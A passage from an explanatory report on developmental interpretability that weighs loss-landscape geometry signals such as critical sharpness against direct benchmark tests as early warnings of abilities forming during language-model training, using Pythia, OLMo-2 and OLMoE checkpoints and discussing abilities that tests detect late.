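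Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness on public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. It fell early in training and then rose through the rest of it. They had expected the rise because the learning rate was falling over the same period, which raises the limit on sharpness. They did not compare critical sharpness with when the model gained abilities. The compute needed to measure sharpness is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, but sharpness remains untested as an early warning on large models.

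### Geometry or direct tests

Researchers in developmental interpretability expect geometry to guide the oversight of training because they can measure it automatically, at every checkpoint and in every component, without writing a test for each ability. Ji and colleagues hope such measurements could show when and where a mechanism forms. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded Urdshals and colleagues' work on large models. Even a signal that gave no lead could show researchers which checkpoints to study. A researcher who co-wrote *Towards Developmental Interpretability* guessed that the information needed to understand a new structure is present at the transition itself.

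Testing models directly at frequent checkpoints identifies the ability, and short tests need very little computation. Pythia models trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step. A test of 1,000 questions, each 200 tokens long, would need forward passes over 200,000 tokens, which is about 3 per cent of the computation for one training step. Measuring critical sharpness on a full batch would take roughly 60 times as much computation as the test. Direct tests need far more computation when they require long answers, extended tasks or extra training beforehand. In those cases, a warning signal that needs little computation could help researchers decide when to run them.

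Tests can also give earlier notice if they award partial credit. In Billa's networks, the probability of the correct answer was halfway through its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent. Accuracy at the halfway point was typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so Billa does not count the ability as acquired, but a developer looking for a warning would want to know about the rise. The rise may not show when the ability will arrive, though. In Howe's runs, early improvement in copying text did not predict when induction would appear.

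Others would forecast abilities from the loss or the training settings. This approach suits induction, which Howe found appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five sets of Pythia checkpoints examined, all with the same batch size and context length. Howe also describes a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox that predicts the timing from such settings before training starts. But for abilities that emerge at random times in different seeds, the settings can give only a range of likely times. The training loss can also be a poor predictor, as it was for OLMoE, whose benchmark scores kept improving long after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off.

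On present evidence, direct tests are the better choice for any ability that a developer can name and easily test. The case for using geometry signals is stronger for abilities that nobody has thought to test, but false alarms are also hardest to recognise there. If a signal raises an alarm and no test score improves, the developer can't tell whether the alarm was false or the tests measured the wrong abilities.

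### An ability that the test does not show

So far, a lead has meant that the signal changes before the model acquires an ability. But a model may have an ability before a test detects it. The signal might then be responding to the ability itself, and its lead over the test would measure the test's delay in detecting that ability.

Two tests of the same ability can give very different results, as in the bracket task of Ji and colleagues. At the end of training, Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket above every other token at 59.5 per cent of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal there. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four kinds of closing bracket, the model ranked the correct one first at 86 per cent of positions. A researcher using the stricter test could therefore date the ability much later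 than one using the fairer test. A signal that came between the two dates would appear to precede the ability on the stricter test and follow it on the fairer one.

Billa found a related gap by training a simple classifier on the networks' internal activity. At checkpoints where a network could not yet do a task, the classifier could already extract the correct answer. The network may have worked out the answer without yet being able to produce it, or the information may have been present without the network having learned to use it. Ji and colleagues could read nesting depth from Pythia-1B's activity before any training, explaining 86 per cent of the variation. A researcher should therefore run the same classifier on an untrained network before concluding that an ability is hidden.

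The two explanations of a lead call for different responses. If the signal changes at step 40,000 and the test score rises at step 60,000, the developer may have 20,000 steps to prepare, or the model may already have the ability at step 40,000. To find out, the developer could give the same worked examples or the same brief extra training to a checkpoint from before the signal changed and one from just after. If both still fail the test, the ability has probably not formed yet. If only the later checkpoint succeeds, the model probably had most of the ability when the signal changed, and anyone with access to that checkpoint could bring it out in the same way.
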